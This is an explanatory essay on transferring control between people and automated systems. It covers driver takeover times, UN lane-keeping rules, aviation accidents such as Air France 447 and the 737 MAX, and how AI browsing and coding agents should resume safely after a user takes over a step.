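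*Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report published by the UK government, distinguishes between perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and predicting what will happen next. A driver who is taking over may see a lorry without realising that it is about to move into her lane. She has to work out what it will do while her workload is suddenly rising, and the thesis *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* identifies such a rise as a possible cause of incidents.

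Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that some researchers count a takeover as complete when the driver's hands return to the wheel, while others wait for the first deliberate steering or braking. Neither event shows that the driver is controlling the vehicle well.

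| Moment | How researchers recognise it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The hands return | The driver touches the wheel or presses a button | She may not have looked at the road |
| She starts to act | The wheel turns by more than 2 degrees, or the brake pedal moves by more than 10% | She may be overreacting or doing the wrong thing |
| Control is good | The car stays in its lane, keeps its distance and moves smoothly | Researchers have no agreed standard for this |

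The time drivers take to put their hands back on the wheel varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A car that gives up control as soon as it detects hands on the wheel may therefore pass it to someone who doesn't yet know what is happening. *Getting the driver back into the loop* notes that drivers can stabilise a car within a few seconds in simple traffic, but benefit from more time for tactical decisions, such as whether to change lanes.

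Good control is also hard to measure. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, and some of them conflict. One team treated a large margin before a possible collision as a sign of a good takeover, but another pointed out that drivers often get this margin by braking abruptly.

A person's first movements after a hand-over may also depend on what she was paying attention to before it. Stasch and Mack, in *When automation fails*, gave 48 people a joystick task along with three other tasks, and the automation of the joystick task failed half the time. In the first two seconds after a failure, people steered more accurately if they had been told to prioritize the joystick task. The difference was small, with the average error rounding to 0.07 in both conditions, and people given this instruction did worse on the other tasks.

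### How long drivers take

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent hand-overs, such as a planned exit from a motorway. In a simulator, 26 drivers either watched the automated system or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take control. Those who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The drivers were travelling at a simulated 70 mph, so the slowest covered about 800 metres before taking control. The requests to take control came every 30 to 45 seconds, so drivers were expecting them. They might have taken longer after an hour without a request.

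Most other experiments have produced much shorter times. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Those at the lower end came from tests in which people only had to react as fast as possible. The highest came from an experiment by Politis and others, in which the request began a 60-second countdown.

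Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within individual studies, which gives better evidence of what causes a delay than comparisons between studies.

| Change in conditions | Effect on the average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Having had the eyes closed | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 seconds longer |
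| A visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds shorter |
| A request, compared with no request | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is better supported, since it also appeared when the researchers compared all the studies and fitted a statistical model to them. Age had no clear effect, even though reactions slow with age. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by being more cautious or less absorbed in other activities.

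Drivers who are given more time to take over respond more slowly because they use the time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how fast a driver can respond and partly on how fast she thinks she needs to. A short time may be a bad sign, because in several experiments people under pressure responded quickly but braked or steered too hard. Eriksson cautioned, when the University of Southampton announced the results, that the seven-second warnings common in emergency studies could cause swerving and harsh braking in routine hand-overs.

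The published averages are also too low because they leave out participants who never responded and so had no takeover time to record. Nearly all of the 129 studies used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, and only five took place in real cars.

Records from real cars show even shorter times. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The people in manufacturers' test cars are usually trained to watch the automation and expect it to fail, which is very different from reading a newspaper. The average therefore doesn't show that ordinary drivers respond faster on the road than in a simulator.

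### Working out a time budget

A designer needs to know how many people will take over too slowly, which an average doesn't show. Takeover times are skewed, with most people responding fairly quickly and a few taking much longer. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape.

For illustration, suppose the median takeover time is 4.5 seconds and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 0.5. To find the share of people who need more than 10 seconds, first calculate how far 10 is above the median on the logarithmic scale:

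ln(10 / 4.5) / 0.5 = 1.60

In a bell curve, about 5.5% of values lie more than 1.60 standard deviations above the mean, so a 10-second time budget would be too short for about one hand-over in 18.

The same calculation works with a published mean *M* and standard deviation *S*. The log-normal distribution that matches them has a median of *M* / √(1 + *S*²/*M*²) and a logarithmic standard deviation of √ln(1 + *S*²/*M*²). Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and others in which drivers were reading before a non-urgent request. Younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.79), and older drivers took 4.33 seconds (standard deviation 1.84).

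| Time budget | Too slow, invented figures | Too slow, younger drivers | Too slow, older drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 19% | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| 10 seconds | 5.5% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 15 seconds | 0.8% | 0.05% | 0.06% |

The published figures give a better result than the invented ones, but the last row depends heavily on the assumption that response times follow a log-normal distribution. Even with the invented figures, only about one hand-over in 4,000 would take longer than 25.7 seconds. A set of 500 hand-overs would have a 12% chance of including one that slow, yet Eriksson and Stanton saw one with only 26 drivers. So very slow responses may be more common than a log-normal distribution predicts.

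These calculations also count the driver's first deliberate action as success. If every driver needed another three seconds to get the car under good control, a 10-second budget would leave seven seconds for that first action. With the invented figures, the share of failures would rise from 5.5% to 19%.

Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget for each hand-over to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. Across ten experiments, the budgets that researchers recommended exceeded the typical takeover time by an average of 6 seconds. This average is weak evidence for how long the buffer should be, because in eight of the ten experiments the recommended budget was either the longest tested or the only one tested, so longer budgets might have worked better.

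Warning the driver too early can also cause problems. If she sees nothing wrong when the request arrives, she may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues expect results to improve as the time budget grows and then worsen if it becomes unnecessarily long, but they don't say where the turning point is. It probably comes later for a motorway exit the driver knows about than for a fault she can't see.

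### Why the machine needs a safe fallback

No practical budget is long enough for everyone. With the invented figures, cutting missed hand-overs to one in 1,000 would take a budget of about 21 seconds, and cutting them to one in 100,000 would take about 38. A car at 130 km/h travels nearly 1.4 kilometres in 38 seconds. It might have data on a motorway exit that far ahead, but not on a load that has just fallen off a lorry. And a driver who has fainted won't take over however long the car waits.

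If the machine switches off at the end of a 10-second budget whether or not the driver has taken over, about 55,000 in a million hand-overs would leave nobody driving. The machine therefore has to keep control until the driver takes it, and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if she doesn't. If one such manoeuvre in 100 ended in a collision, missed hand-overs would lead to about 550 collisions per million hand-overs.

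A fallback also reduces the harm from setting the time budget too short, because the usual result is an unnecessary stop. But stopping on a motorway is dangerous, so designers still have good reason to give drivers enough time.

### The rules for automated lane keeping

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires such a fallback in automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer and control speed on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original regulation took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The 2023 version raised this to 130 km/h and set out the following rules for a hand-over, which it calls a "transition demand".

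| Situation | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| The system is active | Handle all situations, including failures, and let the driver override it at any time |
| It is approaching a planned limit, such as a motorway exit | Ask early enough that it can still stop before the limit if she doesn't respond |
| It detects an unplanned limit, such as roadworks | Ask as soon as it detects the limit |
| It has asked the driver to take over | Keep driving, switch off any built-in display she is using for other activities, and strengthen the warning within four seconds |
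| She takes hold of the wheel | Confirm that she is attentive before giving up control in response |
| She does not take over | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request |
| The system or the vehicle has a severe failure | Begin the manoeuvre without waiting ten seconds if necessary |

The United Nations treaty record lists further amendments since then, most recently in January 2026, so manufacturers need to check the current text before relying on these details.

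The attentiveness check distinguishes a driver who is ready to drive from one who only has their hands on the wheel, but a driver can look at the road without understanding what is happening. The rule sets ten seconds as the minimum wait before the manoeuvre, which doesn't imply that every driver can take over in that time. An earlier review by Walch and others described ten seconds as adequate, but Zhang and colleagues warn that their own, much larger collection of averages cannot establish a safe time budget.

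The rule for planned limits determines how far ahead the car must request a handover. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then slows by 4 metres per second every second, the strongest braking the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre, it needs another 163 metres to stop. It must therefore request the handover at least 524 metres before the planned limit. At 60 km/h, it needs about 200 metres, so the higher speed limit means the car needs information about the road much further ahead.

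An obstacle may appear too late for the car to hand over control. At 130 km/h, a car reaches an object 200 metres away in about five and a half seconds, less than the ten-second wait. The car has to avoid the collision itself, with an emergency manoeuvre if necessary, because the regulation makes it responsible for driving until the driver takes over. This is sensible, since a driver who has been reading is less prepared than the car for a sudden obstacle.

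Where the car stops matters too. The 2023 version allows suitable systems to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so a car may be able to reach the hard shoulder instead of stopping in traffic.

### Giving back control in stages

In a graduated transfer, the machine returns one function at a time, so the driver can settle in while it is still helping. A car might first slow down and leave a larger gap to the vehicle in front, then hand over the steering, and finally the speed control. The driver has less to do at each step, but more chances to misunderstand which functions she controls.

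A spoken briefing can come before any of these steps. The car might say that the left lane closes in 800 metres and that a lorry is alongside, then ask the driver to confirm that she has seen it. Bainbridge's operators spent a quarter of an hour in the control room before taking over, and the briefing would give the driver a shorter version of that preparation. A briefing takes time, however, and participants in the experiment with the 60-second countdown took control after an average of 19.8 seconds. A briefing therefore suits a planned exit better than a fault.

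The designer can also blend the steering. Let *w* be the machine's share of authority, which falls gradually from 1 to 0:

steering angle = *w* × machine's angle + (1 − *w*) × driver's angle

Halfway through the handover, *w* is 0.5. If the machine would turn the wheels 2 degrees to the right and the driver would turn them 6 degrees, the wheels turn 4 degrees to the right.

Suppose the driver's steering errors are typically three times as large as the machine's when she first resumes steering, and the two sets of errors are independent. If the machine's typical error is 1 and its share of the authority is *w*, the blended error is √(*w*² + 9(1 − *w*)²). This is about 0.95 when the machine has 90% of the authority, 1.6 when each has half, and 2.7 when the machine has 10%. The early part of the blend therefore gives the driver some practice without reducing accuracy. The later part is safe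 only if her errors have shrunk by then, so authority should shift to her no faster than her steering improves.

Blending is dangerous when the driver's and the machine's commands conflict. If the machine steers 5 degrees to the left of an obstacle and the driver steers 5 degrees to the right, averaging the two commands would steer the car straight into it. One remedy is to give the driver full control as soon as she makes a strong movement, but a startled driver may also jerk the wheel, and the car can't easily distinguish a well-judged swerve from a panicked one.

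A machine cannot blend its steering with the driver's if it can no longer detect the lane. A graduated transfer therefore has to begin while the machine still works, before it reaches its limit.

### Haptic shared control and traded control

Haptic shared control lets the driver feel the automation's steering through the wheel and push against it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared it with traded control in a simulator with 24 drivers.

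The drivers steered along a two-way country road at 50 km/h, a speed they could not change, and overtook slower vehicles amid oncoming traffic. Each driver completed four trials with shared control and four with traded control, each lasting less than two minutes. In every trial, the automation failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning the driver.

In the traded version, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than a small force to the wheel. It gradually started steering again once she had relaxed her grip for more than a second. In the shared version, the automation stayed active the whole time.

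| Measure | Result with shared control, compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction to the failure | Faster, by 1.33 standard deviations |
| Greatest force the driver used | Lower, by 0.57 standard deviations |
| Smallest time to a collision | Longer, by 0.35 standard deviations |
| Number of driver interventions | Higher, by 1.37 standard deviations |
| Conflict between the driver's and the machine's steering forces | No significant difference |
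| Rate of steering corrections | No significant difference |
| Smoothness of the car's path | No significant difference |
| Deviation from the machine's planned path | No significant difference |

Drivers reacted faster with shared control, but the researchers identified a reaction differently in the two modes. They looked for the start of a conflict between the two steering forces in shared control, and for the moment when authority passed to the driver in traded control. They also counted interventions differently, so the definitions may explain some of the difference on both measures.

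The longer time to a collision is more directly relevant to safety, but the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.03) and would not have been after a standard correction for testing eight measures. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary because the participants were a small, similar group from one university community. They also chose simple versions of both modes, and the traded mode lacked the requests and warnings that a real car would give.

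Across both modes, drivers who reacted later tended to report feeling more in control of the car. George and colleagues expected the opposite. They suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may make the driver feel more in control. A designer who relied on these ratings might choose a system that makes people intervene late.

The experiment didn't test whether a gradual hand-over is better than an abrupt one, because the traded version gave up control at once and the shared version kept the machine involved throughout. Four participants said the effort of readjusting after abrupt takeovers reduced their sense of control. But others disliked the machine pushing against them, and one felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force certain moves. In a gradual hand-over, the machine could push against the person in the same way if its authority falls too slowly.

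A direct test would give two groups the same warning, explanation and time budget, and vary only how gradually the machine gives up control. It would then measure how well people drove over the next half-minute, including when they disagreed with the machine. Stanton's recommendation of gradual transfers is plausible, but without such a test a designer can't say how much risk they remove.

### The loss of Air France 447

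The pilots of Air France flight 447 had no gradual transfer of control when the automation disconnected. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night, in some turbulence. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, found in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the aircraft's computers received conflicting readings. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the system that controlled engine thrust. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its nose is so high relative to the airflow that the wings lose much of their lift.

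| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| First seconds | One co-pilot took control and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft began to climb |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning, which had already sounded briefly, started again and continued for 54 seconds |
| About a minute and a half | The captain returned, by which time the aircraft had stalled and was falling |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board |

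The pilots lost reliable airspeed readings for only about a minute. An aircraft in steady cruise will keep flying safely if the pilots hold suitable nose and thrust settings, and the procedure for lost airspeed readings relies on this. The crew did not carry out the procedure, and they never recognised that the aircraft had stalled.

Almost every step of the hand-over was missing or went wrong. The machine detected its limit and signalled that the autopilot had disconnected, but no display clearly showed that the speed readings disagreed. The pilots had no time budget, because the automation withdrew at the moment it warned them. One of them took the controls within seconds, so the measured takeover time would have been short, but the crew never regained good control. The BEA concluded that the startle effect played a major part in this failure. It also found that the co-pilots had no training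 in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, so skill was a problem as well as design.

The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again.

Both pilots were qualified to fly the aircraft, but their ordinary competence was a poor guide to what would happen, because their chance of failure in those first seconds was far higher than in normal flight. We can't tell from this one accident how often a hand-over like this fails. Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control of their aircraft.

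An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, but its autopilot may have a safer fallback than disconnecting at once. The aircraft's instruments still measured its attitude correctly. An autopilot that held the nose and thrust steady for a minute while announcing that the speed readings disagreed would have given the pilots time to work out what had happened. Designers would have to test whether this fallback was safe in turbulence and how the pilots would take over.

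## Handing control back to the machine

A driver who has steered through roadworks can usually choose when to return control to the car, and can keep driving if the car isn't ready. A hand-back is therefore rarely as urgent as a hand-over. Most of its risk comes from the machine not detecting what the person changed while it was off, or from the person believing the machine is doing something it isn't.

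### The steps of a hand-back

Before taking control, the machine has to check that it is within the conditions it was designed for. Under the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, the system may switch on only when the driver deliberately requests it. The driver must be in their seat with the belt fastened, the car must have detected no faults in its own systems, and the road and weather must be suitable. If the system does not switch on, the car has to make this unmistakable, because if the driver doesn't notice and lets go of the wheel, nobody is steering.

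The machine then needs information about what the person changed. Suppose a driver sets the cruise control to 110 km/h, brakes to leave the motorway and presses "resume" in a village. The car accelerates towards 110 because that speed is still stored. A safer design would discard old targets after a hand-over, or display them for the driver to confirm.

*Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an accident in which an autopilot followed an outdated plan. During a test flight of an Airbus A330 at Toulouse in 1994, the pilot switched on the autopilot six seconds after take-off. The aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet per minute with both engines working, and the autopilot used that rate to plan how to level off smoothly at 2,000 feet. Two seconds later, the crew reduced the left engine to idle to simulate a failure. The aircraft could now climb at only 2,000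 feet per minute, but the autopilot kept raising the nose to achieve the planned climb. The nose reached 31.6 degrees before the captain disconnected the autopilot, too late to prevent a crash.

Next, both sides have to confirm who controls which function. Pilots do this aloud. One says "you have control", and the other answers "I have control". A car can list each function it now controls, such as steering and speed. A single light marked "auto" doesn't show which functions those are.

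The person should watch the machine for the first moments after it takes control. She has just been doing the job, so she knows the situation better than she will in ten minutes and is well placed to notice a mistake. The machine can help by starting from the current steering angle and speed instead of jumping to its own settings, which control engineers call bumpless transfer.

### Partial disengagement and mode confusion

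In some cars, turning the wheel cancels the automatic steering but leaves the cruise control on, while pressing the brake cancels both. The first case is partial disengagement, in which the person takes back some functions and the machine keeps others. A driver who swerves around a pothole may think she controls everything, or may think the car is steering again when it is only holding its speed. Either mistake is mode confusion, a false belief about what the machine is currently set to do.

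Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed at San Francisco in July 2013 partly because none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that the autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2014 report that the Boeing 777 was too high on its approach and that the pilot selected an autopilot mode that began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode that did not control speed. The speed fell more than 30 knots below its target, and the aircraft struck a sea wall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

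The pilot had deliberately taken back control of the flight path but didn't realise he had also taken back control of the speed, so for a while nobody was controlling the speed. A designer can reduce this danger by making sure that transferring one function never transfers another as a side effect, or by having the machine announce any function it has dropped.

Confusion can also arise when a person gives the machine an instruction. In 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg wanted the autopilot to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. According to Inagaki, the autopilot was in a mode that treated the setting as a rate of descent, and it flew the plane into a mountain while descending at 3,300 feet per minute. The official inquiry considered mode confusion a probable explanation but could not rule out others.

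### How long each side should keep control

Even a well-executed hand-back can come too soon. The two-threshold rule stops a noisy measurement from switching control back and forth, but Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, point out another cause of rapid switching. Suppose the machine takes over a task from an overloaded pilot, then soon returns it because the situation has settled. Picking the task up again is hard work, which may raise the pilot's workload enough to trigger the automation again.

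Their remedy is a minimum time between transfers, during which a function cannot change hands. They do not say how long this should be, but a designer can estimate it from the costs of transfer. A switch to the better performer and back again pays for itself only after

minimum time = (*t* + *u*) / difference in failure rates

where *t* and *u* are the extra chances of failure from the hand-over and the hand-back. In the earlier example of heavy rain, having the person in control prevented 0.009 failures per hour. If the hand-over adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of failure and the hand-back adds 1 in 5,000, she should keep control for at least four minutes and 40 seconds.

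The minimum must also be long enough for the receiver to settle in. Some drivers need almost half a minute just to take over, so a car that takes control back after 20 seconds may interrupt them before they have understood the road. The minimum for driving should therefore probably be minutes rather than seconds, though it should never prevent a transfer in an emergency. If the person has to watch a quiet display, their turn should last no more than about half an hour.

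### The short-cycle experiments

In the early 1990s, the US Navy paid for several experiments on how frequent transfers affect people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991) tested 24 young adults, none of them pilots, on a desktop flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a drifting symbol in the centre of a window, watched four engine gauges for faults and pumped fuel between tanks.

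Each session lasted 30 minutes. Participants did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for the next ten, and then did all three by hand again. They completed four sessions over two days. Six of the 24 participants were a control group who never used automation and did an unrelated reaction-time task in the middle ten minutes.

| Average result | Manual work before | Manual work after |
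|---|---|---|
| Joystick error, in screen units | 135 | 128 |
| Time to respond to a faulty gauge | 3.79 seconds | 3.47 seconds |
| Faulty gauges detected | 86% | 83% |
| Error in fuel level | 464 gallons | 443 gallons |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so the researchers found no evidence that returning to manual control hurt performance. While one task was automated, people did the other two about 12.5% better on average, but this benefit was reliable only in the first session.

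The finding that transfers do not harm performance is weaker than it looks. People were improving with practice, which could have hidden a loss in the second manual period. Parasuraman and colleagues could have checked this with the control group, but they made no further use of it because they had found no loss to explain. Averaging over ten minutes also hides brief disturbances. If someone's joystick error doubled for the first 15 seconds after a hand-over, the ten-minute average would rise by only 2.5%. According to Inagaki, another experiment from the same laboratory found drawbacks as well as benefits.

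Scallen, Hancock and Duley used much shorter cycles. Six pilots, who averaged about 3,700 flying hours, did a similar set of tasks while the joystick task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Each pilot completed nine five-minute trials, one for each combination of the three cycle lengths and three difficulty levels.

The pilots steered most accurately with the 15-second cycle, significantly better than with the 60-second cycle. They also tended to report more effort and time pressure with the shortest cycle, though these differences narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.08 and 0.06). The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that very short cycles disrupt performance, and Inagaki repeats this. The joystick results show the opposite, and Scallen and colleagues themselves call them counter-intuitive.

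The short cycle may have helped by giving pilots frequent rests. In a second analysis, limited to the first 15 seconds after each automated period, the length of the cycle made no difference to steering. Pilots on longer cycles did worse later in each turn at the controls. The experiment had no condition in which pilots steered throughout, so it can't show how much the switching itself harmed steering.

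There were some signs that hand-overs hurt performance. Three of the five pilots who answered a questionnaire said they couldn't steer at their best immediately after a hand-over. In the first 15 seconds, the pilots also tended to manage the fuel less well when the steering was difficult (*p* = 0.059). A designer who measures only the function that changed hands could miss a decline like this in the person's other work.

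These experiments show that alert people can pass a simple task back and forth with a machine every few minutes, or even several times a minute, without a large average loss in performance. They provide little evidence about hand-overs after hours of watching, because the transfers came at regular intervals and the participants were already busy with other tasks. They also made hand-backs unrealistically easy. The software needed only the symbol's position on the screen, so nothing the person had done could leave it with an outdated plan.

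### When the machine takes control unasked

The person in these experiments knew that control would change. An unexpected transfer is harder to manage, but it can be the only way to prevent an accident. Some fighter aircraft, for example, have an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground. Inagaki explains that when the computer predicts a collision, it warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot doesn't pull up hard enough, the computer takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre.

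The US Air Force has used an automatic recovery system on its F-16s since 2014. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and could not have responded to a warning, but the system pulled his aircraft out of a dive.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that also moved the controls without a command from the pilots. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. Indonesia's accident investigators found in their 2019 final report that MCAS activated repeatedly as the pilots struggled to bring the nose back up. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

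| | Ground collision avoidance | MCAS as first built |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence it used | The aircraft's flight path and a map of the terrain | One angle sensor, although the aircraft had two |
| What the pilot knew about it | It gave a warning before acting | The pilots' manuals did not describe it |
| What happened if the pilot acted | It left the recovery to the pilot | It stopped, but could start again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch |
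| When it finished | When the aircraft was safe from the ground | It could repeat for as long as the sensor gave a high reading |

Each time the pilots used the switch on the control column to move the stabiliser, they took control of it. Five seconds after they let go, MCAS could take control back. This minimum time between transfers was far too short, and MCAS took no account of the pilots having just reversed what it had done. One activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot undid only 2 of those degrees each time, five rounds would leave the stabiliser 2.5 degrees further towards a dive.

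In March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the stabiliser, but then found the stabiliser too hard to move by hand. Flight data in the investigators' preliminary report show that the motor was working again shortly before the crash, which killed all 157 people on board. The pilots made two brief corrections with the motor, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down. They could not use the motor again without also letting MCAS use it.

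Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column. A machine that takes control unasked should at least meet these conditions, because it may be wrong when the person is right.

A machine can also work against a person while following instructions exactly. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He pushed the nose down to continue his descent but didn't cancel the command correctly. Inagaki explains that the autopilot treated his push as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, and used the stabiliser to counteract it. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

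People may struggle to find a way out of such a conflict. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, report an experiment in which a conflict with the machine led operators to persist with what they were doing and narrow their attention. A pilot in this state may keep pushing and never think of the switch that would end the conflict. It is safer if a firm, sustained push disconnects the machine.

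### Who should have the final authority

A common principle in aviation is that the person must always be able to overrule the machine. Inagaki tests this principle against the collision advisories from TCAS, a device on airliners that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The warning comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and the pilot should respond within five seconds. TCAS cannot fly the manoeuvre itself, and a pilot who is sure the advice is wrong may ignore it.

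That freedom is dangerous because the devices on two aircraft coordinate their advice. On 1 July 2002, two airliners were converging over southern Germany. TCAS told one crew to descend and the other to climb, but an air traffic controller had told the second crew to descend, and they followed his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. A similar conflict had caused a near miss over Japan in January 2001. *Dynamical and Complex Behaviors in Human-Machine Co-Adaptive Systems* (Sawaragi, 2005) recounts that the captain of a Boeing 747 ignored an instruction to climb and kept descending while the other aircraft also descended on its device's advice.

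A pilot in this position can't tell alone whether the advice is safe, because that depends on what the other crew has been told. This is a good argument for giving the machine more authority, and international rules now tell pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise. Airbus has gone further and offers an autopilot that can fly the manoeuvre, though the pilot can still disconnect it.

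Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, work out when a machine should act and when it should only warn. In their main example, the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver doesn't react. Let *d* be the chance that the machine recognises the danger, *n* the chance that it correctly detects that she is not braking, and *r* the chance that she responds to a warning in time. If the machine's two judgements fail independently, then

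chance that a warning prevents the accident = *d* × *n* × *r*

chance that automatic braking prevents it = *d* × *n*

Automatic braking is therefore at least as good as a warning at preventing this accident, and better if drivers sometimes miss or ignore warnings. But a false alarm is more serious if the machine acts on it, because the car behind may hit a car that brakes for no reason.

We can compare these effects using invented numbers. Suppose that on 100 out of 100,000 occasions when a driver isn't braking, the car ahead is braking dangerously. The machine detects 95 of the 100 and always detects whether she is braking. If she responds to 70% of warnings, warnings prevent about 67 accidents and automatic braking prevents 95. If the machine also mistakes 0.1% of the safe situations for dangerous ones, it brakes needlessly about 100 times. With one collision for every 50 needless stops,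 automatic braking causes two accidents but prevents 28 more than warnings do. If it instead mistakes 2% of the safe situations for dangerous ones, it causes about 40 accidents, which is more than the extra 28 it prevents, so the car should only warn.

A machine can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence before it decides. Inagaki and Sheridan note that waiting makes a warning less useful, because the driver has less time to respond. The delay does less harm when the machine acts by itself, which is a reason to design machines that intervene late and only when a collision is almost certain.

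The machine can also resist a person's action without completely overriding it. If a driver starts to change lanes into the path of a faster car, her car can briefly stop responding to her steering, which Inagaki and Sheridan call hard protection. Soft protection only makes the wheel stiffer, so she can still turn it if she has seen something the machine hasn't detected. This suits a machine that is sometimes wrong, but it won't stop a driver who is wrongly certain that the lane change is safe.

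Authority can also change hands within seconds. If an engine fails during take-off, the pilot has a second or two to decide whether to stop. Above a certain speed, the aircraft must continue because too little runway is left. Inagaki analysed this decision with a probability model in which both the alarm and the pilot could be wrong. Well below that speed, the pilot should decide. Very close to it, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate, because stopping too late is dangerous. In between, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

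At present the alarm reports an engine failure, and the pilot has to work out whether to stop or go at the current speed. Inagaki suggested displaying the required action directly. In an experiment with two colleagues, Inagaki found that this made people's decisions more accurate, but not as accurate as transferring authority to the machine did.

There is a good case for giving the machine final authority when the person can't respond in time and a wrong intervention does less harm, on average, than a missed one, so the principle that a person must always have final authority is too strong. Ground collision avoidance meets this standard, but MCAS did not, because one faulty sensor could make it intervene wrongly and repeatedly.

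### AI agents that browse and write code

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions such as clicking on a web page or editing a file. Its user often takes over for one step and then lets it continue. The user seldom has to hand control back quickly, but the agent may need far more information about what changed in the meantime than a cruise control does.

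An agent might be booking a train and a hotel for Friday when it reaches a login page and asks the user to take over. She logs in, sees that Saturday is cheaper and changes the ticket. When the agent resumes, the page shows a ticket ready for payment. Unless it checks the date again, it will book the hotel for the wrong night. Even if it notices the new date, it can't tell whether she meant to change it.

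Privacy protections can make it harder to hand control back. When OpenAI introduced its browser agent Operator in January 2025, it described a takeover mode for entering passwords and payment details, in which the agent doesn't take screenshots or collect what the user types. This is sensible, but it leaves the agent with no record of what the user did, so it has to work out what changed from the page it finds afterwards.

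Coding agents have a similar problem with files. If a programmer renames a function while the agent is paused, the agent may work from the old text and undo her change. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the agent's checkpoints, which let a user return to an earlier state, do not normally capture edits made outside the program. A simple safeguard is to compare each file with the version the agent last read and make the agent read it again if they differ.

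An agent may also repeat work it has already done. According to the documentation for LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, a program that resumes after waiting for a person restarts the current step from the beginning. If that step sent an email before the pause, the agent will send it again unless the developer has prevented this.

The four steps of a hand-back would catch many of these errors. The agent would check that it still has the access it needs and reread the page or files. It would then tell the user what appears to have changed and what it will do next, and she would watch its first action. It should also ask again before paying or deleting anything, because an approval she gave before taking over may no longer fit the situation.

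Research on agents suggests that brief human interventions can help them complete more tasks. In *CowPilot*, Huq and colleagues (2025) tested a browser agent that users could pause, correct and restart. The user and agent together completed 95% of the tasks, more than the agent did alone, and the user performed only 15.2% of the steps. These were case studies on five common websites, and the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent resumed after misinterpreting what the user had done.

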